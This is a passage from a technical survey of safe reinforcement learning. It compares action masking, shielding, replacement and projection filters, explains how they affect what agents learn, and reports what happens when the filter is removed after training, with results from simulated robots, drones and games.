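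If only the executed action is recorded, the learner gets no data about opening the valve at 95 litres. As under a mask, the estimated value of "open" in that state depends on its starting value and on what the network learns elsewhere. If that estimate is 10, the agent may keep proposing to open the valve, and nothing corrects the mistake because each veto produces a record about "closed". The false 10 can also spread to earlier states, unless the updates use the restricted maximum of Kalweit and colleagues.

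With both records, the agent makes two updates from one real step, learning what the executed action is worth and that the proposed action was a bad one.

Which action to record also depends on the learning algorithm. Krasowski and colleagues expect the executed action to suit off-policy algorithms better than on-policy ones, because the current policy did not choose it. For example, suppose a simple policy-gradient learner gets a return of −3 because every step uses energy, and the shield turns every "open" into "closed". If the record always contains "closed", each update makes "closed" less likely and "open" more likely, even though the agent's choice doesn't affect the return. If the record contains the proposed action, the updates cancel out on average. Masking a discrete menu avoids this problem.

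### Why the shield has to stay on

Alshiekh and colleagues always update the executed action with the reward it earned. They consider two options for the vetoed action and warn that, with either option, the shield has to stay active after training.

One option is to give the vetoed action a negative reward. The agent then learns that the action is a bad choice in that state without ever carrying it out. But the final policy may still include unsafe actions, for example because the agent never tried a particular unsafe action in a particular state.

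The other option is to give the vetoed action the same reward as its substitute. An optimal policy can then propose unsafe actions. This does no harm while the shield is in place, and the agent doesn't have to learn to avoid those actions, but the same policy would carry them out if the shield were removed.

Ranked lists increase the number of updates. If an agent submits three actions and all are unsafe, it can update all three plus the one the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this on a robot that had to visit two areas of a grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. Only the agent with three-item lists and no penalty found the best path. Agents with one-item lists or with penalties learned worse ones.

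The researchers also show that a learner that converges in an ordinary environment still converges with a shield if two conditions hold. First, the shield must choose its substitutes by a rule that stays constant over time, although the rule may involve chance. Otherwise, the effect of proposing a given action in a given state could change during training. Second, the learner must be able to observe everything the shield's decision depends on, which in the tank includes how long the valve has kept its current setting.

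### When different proposals have the same result

Vetoes can hide information even when the record is accurate. In the robot vacuum cleaner example, suppose projection shortens any move of more than 30 centimetres to 30. The dirt is 20 centimetres away, and the reward for moving d centimetres is −(d − 20)². If the agent proposes 50, the machine moves 30 and the reward is −100. A proposal of 45 or 31 would also earn −100, so the agent cannot tell that shorter moves are better until it tries one below 30.

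This is *action aliasing*, in which many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action. An agent that varies its proposals at random may escape if they are already close to the limit, because it will sometimes propose 28 and see the reward improve. If its proposals start around 50, it may take a long time to escape.

When actions have several dimensions, projection usually hides only some of the differences between unsafe proposals. It moves each one to the nearest point on the edge of the permitted set. Proposals that differ only along the direction of that move therefore produce the same action, but those that differ along the edge still produce different ones. At a corner, however, projection moves a wedge of proposals to the same point.

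Fail-safe replacement causes more aliasing, because in any given state it replaces every unsafe proposal with the same action. The ray mask from the previous section avoids aliasing because its mapping is one-to-one.

### Part of the environment or part of the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with projection. The designer can treat the projection as part of the environment. The agent then learns about the actions it proposes, and the projection is part of how the environment responds to them. Alternatively, the designer can make the projection the last layer of the policy network. The agent then learns about the executed actions, and the training algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one.

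Their analysis concerns *actor-critic* methods, which train a policy network (the *actor*) and a network that estimates returns (the *critic*). They prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. In each, the state leads to a proposal, the proposal to an executed action, and the executed action to a reward and a new state. The arrangements differ only in whether the projection counts as the end of the policy or the beginning of the environment.

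For some algorithms, even the training is identical. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) samples actions from a distribution, and its critic estimates the values of states rather than actions. Its updates depend on the probability of the proposed action, the rewards and the state values, none of which change with where the projection is placed. If both arrangements start from the same networks, they therefore make exactly the same updates.

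The arrangements differ for deterministic policies, which always give the same action in the same state. Algorithms for such policies ask the critic how the return would change if the action changed slightly, and move the action in the better direction. In the vacuum example, both arrangements get stuck at a proposal of 50, but in different places:

- If projection is part of the environment, the critic learns that all proposals above 30 are worth −100. Its slope at 50 is zero, so the actor gets no direction. Markgraf and colleagues call this a *flat-lining critic*.
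- If projection is part of the policy, the critic values the executed move of 30 centimetres. Its slope there is −20, which correctly favours a shorter move. But the algorithm multiplies this by the effect of the proposal on the executed move. Changing 50 to 49 still results in 30, so that effect is zero, and so is the product.

The zero slope is exact in the policy arrangement because it comes from the geometry of the projection, while in the environment arrangement it appears only if the critic is accurate. A real critic is an approximation, and its errors may leave a slope the actor can follow. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more damage when projection is part of the policy.

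An example with a quadrotor in one fixed state illustrates both problems. The best action in that state was safe, and a policy trained without projection had reached it after 50 updates. In the environment arrangement, the proposals never entered the permitted set, and projecting them would not have produced the best action either. The policy arrangement also failed to reach the best action.

### Restoring the missing signal

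The usual remedy in the environment arrangement is an intervention penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w × (distance between proposed and executed action)²

With w = 0.5, the penalty is 200 points for the vacuum cleaner's proposal of 50 but only 180.5 for 49, so the critic's estimates now rise as proposals move back towards 30. A constant penalty would make every proposal above 30 equally bad and leave the estimates flat there. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the estimates also include penalties that the agent is likely to incur later. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments, some on quadrotor hardware, in which penalties proportional to the correction often worked better than constant penalties or none.

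In the policy arrangement, adding the penalty to the reward doesn't help, because the algorithm still multiplies the critic's slope by zero. Earlier researchers instead added the squared distance directly to the actor's loss. This term pulls unsafe proposals towards the permitted set, but the pull weakens near the edge, so the vacuum cleaner's proposal would stall near 30 instead of reaching 20. The term also doesn't account for later vetoes.

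Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic* for this arrangement, an extra network that estimates the total present and future penalties a proposal will lead to. Its signal reaches the actor without passing through the projection, so it isn't multiplied by zero and can move proposals into the interior of the permitted set.

The researchers tested these methods on four simulated tasks with seven training runs per setting. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, managing a building's heating and electricity costs, and steering around obstacles to a goal. The deterministic algorithm was twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3).

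Without any remedy, TD3 did clearly better with projection in the environment on every task except the pendulum, where the policy arrangement did slightly better. Several runs in the policy arrangement failed to converge, as the theory suggests. Both remedies for the policy arrangement improved its results on all four tasks, and on each task at least one of them matched or beat the environment arrangement with penalties. The penalty critic was the better remedy on the pendulum, quadrotor and building tasks, where the best action is often well inside the permitted set. The direct distance term was better on the obstacle task, where the shortest route runs along the edge and moving further inside gains little.

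A2C gave the same results in both arrangements, as the researchers had proved it would. Penalties helped it a lot on the pendulum and quadrotor and a little on the building task, but slightly hurt it on the obstacle task. One likely reason for the harm is that A2C's proposals vary at random, so it has to keep some distance from the edge to avoid penalties, which makes the route longer.

These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method, so they show how each performs when well tuned. On the pendulum, large weights made the environment arrangement much worse but hardly affected the policy arrangement with the direct distance term. The policy arrangement took 3 to 12 times as long to run, because the algorithm has to differentiate through the projection at every update. Markgraf and colleagues therefore recommend the plain environment arrangement as a strong starting point,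 especially where a suitable penalty is hard to find.

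## What gets explored, and which method learns better

Masking and vetoing can give two agents different experience, even if the agents start with identical networks and use the same safety check. An agent learns how its environment works from the actions it executes, and the two methods replace the same unsafe proposals with different actions.

### From proposals to executed actions

Suppose a warehouse robot beside a shelf can safely wait, turn left or turn right. Its policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and gives the remaining 0.6 to movements that would hit the shelf. The table shows how often the robot carries out each safe action under different rules.

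| | Wait | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Random replacement | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Fail-safe replacement (always wait) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Replacement by the safe action with the highest estimated value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Masking divides each safe action's probability by 0.4, the sum of the safe probabilities. Random replacement splits the unsafe 0.6 equally among the safe actions, adding 0.2 to each, while the fail-safe controller adds all 0.6 to waiting. The last row follows an option that Pranger and Könighofer suggest for choosing substitutes, and assumes that turning right currently has the robot's highest value estimate.

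In 1,000 visits to this spot, the robot turns left about 250 times with a mask and 300 times with random replacement, but only 100 times under the other two rules. If the robot has wrongly judged turning left to be a bad choice, those two rules give it far fewer chances to correct the mistake.

Masking and random replacement differ more when the agent strongly prefers one of the safe actions. Suppose the probabilities are 0.01 for waiting, 0.01 for turning left and 0.38 for turning right. A mask preserves these proportions, so the robot turns right 95% of the time. With random replacement, it turns right 58% of the time and tries each of the other two 21% of the time. Krasowski and colleagues point out that random replacement encourages exploration but makes less use of what the agent already knows. This effect fades if the agent learns to propose fewer unsafe actions, because the system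 then replaces fewer actions at random.

### Why projection crowds the edge

With continuous actions, projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the permitted set. Suppose a car can steer between −10 and 10 degrees, only −4 to 4 is safe, and an untrained agent proposes all angles equally often. Projection leaves the 40% of proposals that are already safe unchanged, and turns 30% into exactly −4 degrees and 30% into exactly 4. The car therefore steers at one of these two angles on 60% of its steps and rarely tries any given angle between them. Random replacement, or a mask that rescales the steering range, would spread the executed angles evenly from −4 to 4.

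Crowding can also restrict what the agent can do next. Krasowski and colleagues found that an action on the edge of the permitted set often led to a state where that set was small, and that a few unsafe proposals in a row could quickly make it very small. For example, a car that always steers as close to a barrier as the check allows can soon do little except steer away from it.

### What the agent never finds out

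Neither method shows the agent what a barred action would have done. A mask leaves no record of the action. A veto can teach the agent that the system rejects a proposal, but the recorded next state results from the substitute action, so the warehouse robot never learns how hard it would have hit the shelf. Krasowski and colleagues note that an unprotected agent may sometimes understand its environment better because it has tried unsafe actions.

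This missing experience doesn't have to limit how well the agent eventually performs. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a *perfect filter*, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system inside its winning region, the set of states from which the system can always avoid failure.

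The result follows from comparing the best return with the filter to the best return of any safe policy:

- A policy that proposes only safe actions behaves the same with and without the filter. The best return with the filter is therefore at least as high as that of the best safe policy.
- Whatever a policy proposes, the filter turns it into safe actions. The resulting behaviour is itself a safe policy, so it cannot earn more than the best one.

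The two returns are therefore equal. The agent experiences the filter as part of the environment and does not need to know about it. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time, that training starts from safe states, and that the same filter stays on after training. In simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues' filtered agents committed no violations during training and performed as well as or better than unfiltered ones.

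The same reasoning applies to a mask that permits every safe action. So if the check is perfect, masks and vetoes have the same best achievable return, and any lasting difference between them must come from how well the agent learns in the time available.

The first half of the argument fails when the check is over-cautious, because the check then changes some policies that were already safe. Suppose a robot can safely pass through a gap with 10 centimetres to spare on each side, but the check requires 20. If the best safe route runs through the gap, the robot will settle on a detour and never learn from experience that the shorter route was safe. Krasowski and colleagues give the extreme case of a car that stays at the side of the road forever.

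Masks are more prone to this problem because they need the whole permitted set in advance, whereas a veto only has to check the proposed action and have one safe substitute ready. For example, the simple rescaling mask excludes safe steering angles whenever the safe range is off-centre. A veto based on the same safety check would allow those angles.

### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

The 2023 version of Krasowski and colleagues' survey contains the first comparison of masking, replacement and projection on the same tasks. The two tasks were to balance a pendulum and to hold a quadrotor steady at a point in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. The researchers used five learning algorithms: DQN, TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC, an off-policy method that rewards varied behaviour), and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with a discrete menu. They trained each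 combination ten times, for 60,000 steps per run on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All the methods used the same set of safe states, and masking of continuous actions used the rescaling formula.

The methods differed little on the pendulum task. Nearly every combination ended with an average reward between −0.06 and −0.15, close to what unprotected agents earned. The differences were clearer on the quadrotor task. The table shows average rewards over 30 test episodes for agents that learned from the proposed action without an intervention penalty. Values closer to zero are better.

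| Quadrotor | Masking | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| DQN, discrete | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| TD3, continuous | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |

Random replacement earned the most reward during training when averaged over all five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues concluded that it performed best. But masking did best with TD3, and with continuous PPO, projection beat both masking and random replacement. Some of the gaps are also small compared with the variation between episodes. For discrete PPO, the standard deviation was 0.14 to 0.16 for all three methods.

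Projection intervened much more often than replacement. With SAC, it changed the agent's action in 52% of test steps, compared with 5% for random replacement. Part of the reason may be that projection leaves the system at the edge of the safe region, where the agent's next proposed action is more likely to be unsafe. A random safe action often moves the system further inside.

Protection greatly improved TD3, SAC and continuous PPO, which scored between −0.86 and −0.90 without it, far below every protected version. It did not improve discrete PPO, which scored −0.11 without protection, the same as its best protected version.

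A constant penalty for interventions improved the average results of both replacement and projection, though not with every algorithm. For discrete PPO with projection, it raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut the share of steps with an intervention from 46% to 2%. For continuous PPO, it raised the reward with random replacement from −0.39 to −0.28 but slightly lowered it with projection, from −0.31 to −0.33.

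Krasowski and colleagues recommended fail-safe replacement with a penalty because it is simple to build and was among the best performers. They advised against projection unless the designer already has a suitable controller, because small numerical errors could leave the optimisation problem without a solution.

### Restricting the agent during training or only afterwards

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) reached a different ranking, finding "pre-shielding" better than "post-shielding". Its pre-shield masks unsafe actions from the start of training, while its post-shield vetoes them only after training. The post-shielded agent therefore learns without a shield, although it may receive a penalty for violations. Because the study compares training with and without the restriction, it cannot show whether masks or vetoes are better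 during training.

The five tasks were crossing a line before time runs out, keeping a ball bouncing with few hits, following another car closely, regulating a voltage converter and running an oil pump. The researchers trained each configuration ten times and tested each resulting agent on 1,000 runs. They report that the pre-shielded agents generally did better. In the car-following task, the pre-shielded agent's average cost was 6,912, which is 39% lower than the 11,371 for an agent whose post-shield picked substitutes at random.

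Better substitute actions closed little of that gap. When Brorholt and colleagues optimised the post-shield's substitutes for cost, it fell only to 10,768, and the number of interventions rose by 29%. The agent had already learned plans that relied on unsafe actions, and the shield could only interrupt them. The pre-shielded agents had learned to do well with the actions they would still have after training.

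Vetoes during training can give the same benefit. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a neural-network filter that learns from experience which actions lead to harm. They also trained versions whose task policy did not learn through the filter, then tested both with the filter on. In a simulated driving task, the average return was 19.2 for agents that learned through the filter and 9.0 for those that did not. The second group's results also varied much more across the three training runs. The difference was smaller in a simpler task, where a point on a line had to brake before leaving a safe zone. There, the first group scored −220.6 and the second −230.5, compared with −219.4 for the optimal controller.

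Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. The robot stayed out of them in 99.95% of runs and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered robot, which stayed out in 80% of runs. A conventional filter added to an already trained walking policy could match that safety rate, but its return was at most 2,182, compared with 2,365 for the robot trained through its filter. When the researchers loosened the conventional filter slightly, its return rose to 2,362 and its safety rate fell only to 99.71%. So most of the advantage in this task appeared only at the strictest level of safety. The learned filter is not formally guaranteed to keep the robot safe, because its estimates of harm can be wrong.

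### How much faster filtered agents learn

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect of filtering on learning speed. They trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure-eight whose outermost parts lay just beyond the permitted area. The filter used projection, planning 20 steps ahead to make sure that a safe path existed. The researchers tested three changes to training, separately and together:

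- filtering every action before the drone carried it out
- subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction
- starting every training flight from a state that the filter could certify as safe

With all three changes, the agent reached 80% of its final return in a tenth as many training steps as an agent with none of them. It passed a return of 200, out of a possible 250, in 2.5 times fewer steps. Starting from safe states also made learning much faster, so the speedup was not due to filtering alone.

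The comparison agent also had no penalty for violating the limits. In a separate test against unfiltered agents that did have such a penalty, filtering sped up learning to a return of 200 by a factor of 1.8. The final returns differed less. When all agents were tested with the filter on, the best agent trained with it averaged 214, compared with 210 for the best agent trained without it and 200 for the unfiltered agent that had no penalty.

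Training with the filter took fewer steps, but not always less computing time. The filter solved an optimisation problem at every step, which made training steps about five times slower, so reaching a return of 200 probably took about twice as long. In a more detailed simulation that was already slow to run, unfiltered steps were only about 13% faster. The reduction in steps matters more on a physical robot, where each step takes time and wears out equipment.

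Filtering also prevented most violations during training. The unfiltered agent without a penalty broke the limits in 83% of training steps, while the filtered agents did so in about 0.2%. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had slightly relaxed the filter's limits so that its optimisation problem always had a solution.

Training with the filter also reduced *chattering*, the jerky motion that results when a controller repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter pushes back. The control inputs' rate of change fell from 16.4 with none of the modifications to 7.5 for the filtered agent with the best return. Stronger correction penalties made the flight even smoother, but the strongest one reduced the return to 202.

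The researchers then flew a real drone five times with each controller. The best filtered agent scored 316, compared with 312 for the unfiltered agent with a penalty and 264 for the unfiltered agent without one. Most of the filtered agent's apparent 20% gain therefore came from comparing it with an agent that had no reason to respect the limits during training.

### Why the rankings disagree

Some studies compare a method against no protection, and others compare it against a rival method. Agents in μRTS learned far better with a mask than with penalties, but that test did not include vetoes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did not test masks. Neither result therefore shows whether agents learn better with masks or vetoes, and even the results of direct comparisons depend on several choices.

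**The type of action** affects how much of the permitted set a mask removes. On a discrete menu, a mask can keep every permitted action, although the system may have to check each action at every step. With continuous actions, a simple mask may discard much of the permitted set, while replacement and projection leave every verified proposal unchanged. This may have hurt masking's performance on the quadrotor, where Krasowski and colleagues called its results mixed. Their benchmark predates the more flexible masks that Stolz and colleagues developed in 2024.

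Turning a continuous task into a discrete one can itself hurt performance. In an automated-driving study by Wang (2022), which Krasowski and colleagues describe in their survey, a masked agent reached its goal less often than one that used projection. But the masked agent had only three actions to choose from, which may explain the difference. In a 2021 study of cruise control by Brosowsky and colleagues, also in the survey, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection.

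**The quality of the mask** matters because a mask can remove poor actions as well as unsafe ones. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* reports tests in which an agent had to store and retrieve coloured items with as few colour changes as possible. In one setting, the agent without a mask needed 500,000 steps to earn a positive reward, while agents whose mask removed invalid moves earned one from the first episode. Adding masks based on human rules of thumb improved the results further, and with the largest storage areas the full set of masks roughly halved the number of colour changes. Those masks helped because the rules were good, and a mask built on a bad rule would rule out good solutions, as an over-cautious safety check does.

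**The learning algorithm** determines how useful extra exploration is. In the quadrotor benchmark, DQN chose random actions in about 14% of steps at the start of training, but this soon fell to 0.4%. Random replacement may have supplied exploration that DQN otherwise lacked, which would help explain why replacement did better than masking there. TD3 adds noise to its own actions throughout training, so it had less need for random replacement, and masking did slightly better.

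Ceusters and colleagues found in a 2023 study of energy management that replacing vetoed actions with a fail-safe controller's choices worked better than replacing them with random actions. A fail-safe controller limits exploration, but it can still produce better results if its choices suit the task.

The choice of which action to record for learning can alone reverse the ranking of two methods. Using discrete PPO, an on-policy algorithm, on the quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that random replacement scored −0.13 and masking −0.25 when they recorded the proposed action. When they recorded the executed action instead, random replacement fell to −0.42, and the share of steps that needed an intervention rose from 2% to 82%. The same change barely affected TD3, an off-policy algorithm, whose score moved from −0.19 to −0.18.

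The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action and not only on the unsafe proposal. That advice suits off-policy critics, but for on-policy algorithms, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues specify that the record must contain the proposed action.

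## What the agent does when the restriction is lifted

Most agents in these comparisons had the mask or filter running during their final tests. Some machines will have to work without it, because a real robot may be unable to compute the perfect mask that a simulator supplies, a filter may be too slow for the finished product, and either can break. An agent shows *filter dependence* if it behaves safely only while the mask or veto is in place. Researchers can measure this directly by training an agent under the restriction and then switching the restriction off.

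### Removing a mask

Huang and Ontañón did this with their masked agents in μRTS, the resource-harvesting game.

| Map | Return with mask | Return without mask | Orders to an invalid unit per game (out of 200 at most), without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

A masked action's score gets no gradient, so training directly raised or lowered only the scores of valid squares. Even if valid squares end up with much higher scores than empty ones, the agent can still often pick an empty square when there are many of them. Suppose each of two valid squares is 100 times as likely as each empty one. On a 4×4 map, with 14 empty squares, the agent would pick a valid square 93% of the time. On a 24×24 map, with 574 empty squares, it would do so only 26% of the time.

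Huang and Ontañón describe the result mildly, writing that the agent "still behaves to some extent". On the largest map, a random choice would find a valid unit about once in 288 orders, and the agent did so about once in four. It also scored far higher than any agent trained with penalties on the three larger maps, though the best penalised agent beat it on the smallest map with a score of 40. But an invalid order in μRTS only wastes a step, whereas a delivery robot that picked a dangerous action on one step in a hundred would soon cause a collision.

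Zabounidis and colleagues found a much steeper fall. In the survival game Craftax, agents trained with a mask scored between 30 and 46, depending on the network, and all of them dropped to −0.9 without the true mask. The game deducts 0.1 for each health point lost, so −0.9 is the score of a player who loses nine health points and achieves nothing. In a simpler game about opening doors in a corridor, returns fell from 0.9 or 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the paper lists them under "predicted masks" although these agents had never trained a predictor. An untrained predictor could also have blocked useful actions.

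The researchers trace the failure to the network's internal features. With a mask in place, a network can score well without distinguishing states where an action is valid from states where it isn't. In masked agents, the features of these two kinds of state had a correlation of about 0.8 to 1.0 throughout training.

### Training the network to predict the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues propose a remedy called *feasibility classification*. The network gets an extra output for each action, which estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state. During training, the true mask still restricts the agent's choices and also provides the correct answers for the extra outputs. Because the extra outputs share most of the network with the policy, learning to predict validity changes the features the policy uses. After training, the system permits every action whose predicted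 probability of being valid is above one half.

Not all prediction errors matter equally. If the predictor wrongly bars an action the agent was about to take, behaviour changes at once, while a mistake about an action the agent would never choose has no effect. The training procedure therefore weights each error by

π(a|s) × |log π_true(a|s) − log π_pred(a|s)|

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability for the action, and the other two terms are its probabilities under the true and the predicted mask. This weighting made a large difference. With predicted masks, the largest network scored 43.2 in Craftax, compared with 21.2 when the procedure concentrated on hard-to-classify cases without considering their effect on the policy.

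| Craftax network | Mask only, true mask | Mask and predictor, true mask | Mask and predictor, predicted mask | Trained without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 26.9 |
| Recurrent | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 36.7 |
| Largest | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 43.9 |

The agent that scored 43.2 with predicted masks scored 48.8 with true ones, so switching to predicted masks lowered its score by about 11%. The paper reports a drop of 2% because it compares 43.2 with 43.9, the score of an agent that trained without a mask.

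An agent that never had a mask did about as well in the end, so the mask's main benefit is faster learning. In the corridor game, with a mask and predictor, the largest network needed 65% of its training to reach a return of 1. Without a mask, it needed 84%.

The method needs correct validity labels during training, and the researchers tested it only on discrete menus with symbolic descriptions of the state. The predictor was about 99% accurate, but the weighting gives most importance to errors that change the agent's behaviour most, which need not be the most harmful. A catastrophic action that the policy rarely chooses would get little weight, which is a weakness in a safety measure. The agent also still depends on a mask, although it now computes the mask itself.

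### Removing a filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues retested simulated quadrotors without the filter that had corrected their actions during training. The results depended on how heavily the researchers had penalised corrections.

| Weight of correction penalty | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

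With a weak penalty, the agent could propose actions that would ruin the flight and still lose little reward, because the filter turned them into workable ones. A penalty weight of 10 preserved the average return when the filter was removed, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50.

All the drone policies broke the limits once the filter was off, even those that preserved the return. Heavier penalties led to fewer violations, but the heaviest did not prevent them all. The researchers conclude that the filter should stay on even when training penalises corrections.

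### Why agents trained with a filter collide

Keeping the filter is harder for a team of robots. A filter that prevents collisions between robots needs every robot's position and proposed action, and the number of pairs it must check grows with the square of the team's size. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, report that their filter took 0.3 milliseconds per step for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which was a third of the time available. They therefore wanted a filter that prevents collisions during training and a trained policy that no longer needs it.

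Their filter uses a *control barrier function*. For each obstacle, it computes a number h, which is the gap between robot and obstacle minus a safety margin. For robots that control their speed directly, the rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

With α = 3 per second, a robot 50 centimetres outside the margin may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second. At 10 centimetres the limit is 0.3 metres per second, and at the margin the robot may not approach at all. If the proposed actions break the rule, the filter executes the closest set of actions that obeys it. For robots that control their acceleration, the filter uses a more complicated version of the rule.

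In the main test, three simulated robots started on a circle and had to swap sides, passing four obstacles in the middle. Each robot controlled its acceleration and sensed only what was within 3 metres. The researchers first trained soft actor-critic (SAC) with the filter as part of the environment, and no collisions occurred during training. When they removed the filter, robots collided in 98.3% of episodes. The robots still reached all of their goals, so they had learned the task but not how to avoid collisions.

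Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons why robots trained with a safety filter can fail without it. The first is action aliasing. When a robot proposes to accelerate straight at an obstacle, the filter corrects the movement, but the critic credits the result to the original proposal and so values it far too highly. The second is missing data, because the filter keeps robots out of near-collisions and the policy gets no practice in them. Without the filter, a small error can put a robot in a situation its training did little to prepare it for.

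### Copying the filter into the policy

To deal with the overvalued proposals, the researchers replaced SAC with *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), an algorithm designed to learn from fixed datasets. SAC asks its critic to value new actions drawn from the policy, which may be unsafe proposals with misleading values. IQL learns only from actions the robots executed. It trains a second network, V(s), to estimate how well the better executed actions in a state turn out. It does this by penalising estimates that are too low more than those that are too high. The policy then learns to imitate executed actions, with weights proportional to

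exp(β × (Q(s,a) − V(s)))

so that actions that did better than V(s) count for more. The constant β sets how strongly the policy favours them. Every action it imitates has already passed through the filter.

To make up for the missing data, they used *filter distillation*, which trains the policy to reproduce the filter's corrections. At each update, a program generates 256 practice states. In about 40% of them, robots are within 60 centimetres of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and moving towards it. The rest are recorded states, half of them with random changes. In each state, a simple controller proposes heading for the goal, the filter corrects the proposal, and the policy learns to imitate the corrected action. The robots never carry out these actions, so the practice causes no collisions.

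The researchers then tested each part separately without the filter, first in the training scene and then with 16 robots and two obstacles. Each cell gives the share of episodes with a collision, then the share of robots that reached their goals.

| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAC only | 98.3% / 100% | 100% / 99.7% |
| IQL only | 8.0% / 99.9% | 100% / 99.9% |
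| Distillation only | 0% / 93.2% | 2.0% / 92.6% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% / 95.4% | 13.0% / 99.6% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% / 93.4% | 7.0% / 99.6% |

Learning from executed actions prevented most collisions in the training scene but none in the larger team. Distillation made a bigger difference, and even robots trained with SAC stopped colliding in the training scene when the researchers added distillation. Reinforcement learning mainly helped robots reach their goals, but it made them somewhat less safe. When the researchers cut the weight on distillation to a fifth, the share of robots reaching their goals in the training scene rose from 93.4% to 97.9%, still without collisions. But the share of episodes with collisions among 16 robots rose from 7% to 36%.

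Penalties worked less well here. The researchers also trained SAC with the filter, a penalty for interventions and another for breaking the barrier rule. Without the filter, three robots that controlled their acceleration collided in 23% to 67% of episodes. In the scenes with four obstacles, few robots reached their goals even with the filter on, probably because every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something.

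### Where collisions remained

With local sensing, the combined method had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes, spread over six settings with one or three robots. A run of that length is still compatible with a true rate of about one collision in 600 episodes. Collisions did occur in other conditions:

- **Full observation.** Policies that received the positions of everything in the arena collided in 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles, by cutting through narrow gaps. Policies with local sensing waited instead, and a few more of their robots failed to reach their goals.
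- **More obstacles.** With eight obstacles and full observation, the one policy the researchers trained collided in 98% of episodes.
- **Larger teams.** When the researchers tested policies trained with three robots on larger teams, in scenes with two obstacles, teams of up to eight had no collisions. With twenty robots and random starting points, they collided in 3.3% of episodes.
- **Real drones.** In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other, two drones met in a tight opening between obstacles, and the policy steered them into each other.

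The paper's theory helps to explain this pattern. Let ν be the amount by which a robot exceeds the approach speed that the filter would allow. For robots that control their speed directly, each time step of length Δt satisfies

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) × h(now) − Δt × ν

If ν never exceeds some limit, h never falls below minus that limit divided by α. Errors do not accumulate, because the deeper a robot gets into the margin, the faster the rule requires it to back out. With α = 3 and a margin of 7.5 centimetres, a robot cannot hit an obstacle if its approach speed always stays less than 22.5 centimetres per second above the permitted speed.

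Low error on the practice states does not guarantee low error in use. The proof therefore assumes *coverage*, which means that no region of states is more than C times as common in use as in practice. The probability of hitting a given obstacle at a given step is then at most

C × (average of ν² over the practice states) / (α × margin)²

If the robots often reach states that were rare in training, C is large and the bound is loose. Crowding can cause this. When the researchers moved policies for speed-controlled robots from a scene with five robots to one with 16, the typical excess speed rose from 0.05 to 0.17 metres per second, and collisions rose from 0.7% to 16.3% of episodes. For robots that control their acceleration, the corresponding bound has an extra term that can use up most of the margin, so the evidence for their safety comes from tests.

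### The case for leaving the filter on

Filter dependence need not matter if the filter never comes off. The theorem by Oh and colleagues shows that an agent can match the best safe policy if it trains with a perfect filter, which changes every unsafe action and no safe one, and keeps that filter afterwards. If training stops short of the optimum and the policy's return with the filter is within ε of the best possible, the policy and filter together still come within ε of the best safe policy. The guarantee does not cover the policy without the filter.

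The assumption of a perfect filter is hard to meet. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact computation becomes impractical beyond about six state dimensions, while their simulated car had 40 or 72 observations, depending on the task. They tried two approximations. The first simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre and permitted the action only if the car could come to a safe stop within 100 steps. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second used a neural network to estimate whether the car was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. Neither filter lowered the agents' returns. Approximation errors in a permanent filter can therefore reduce safety without reducing the return. An over-cautious filter instead reduces the return, because it rules out safe behaviour that would have earned more.

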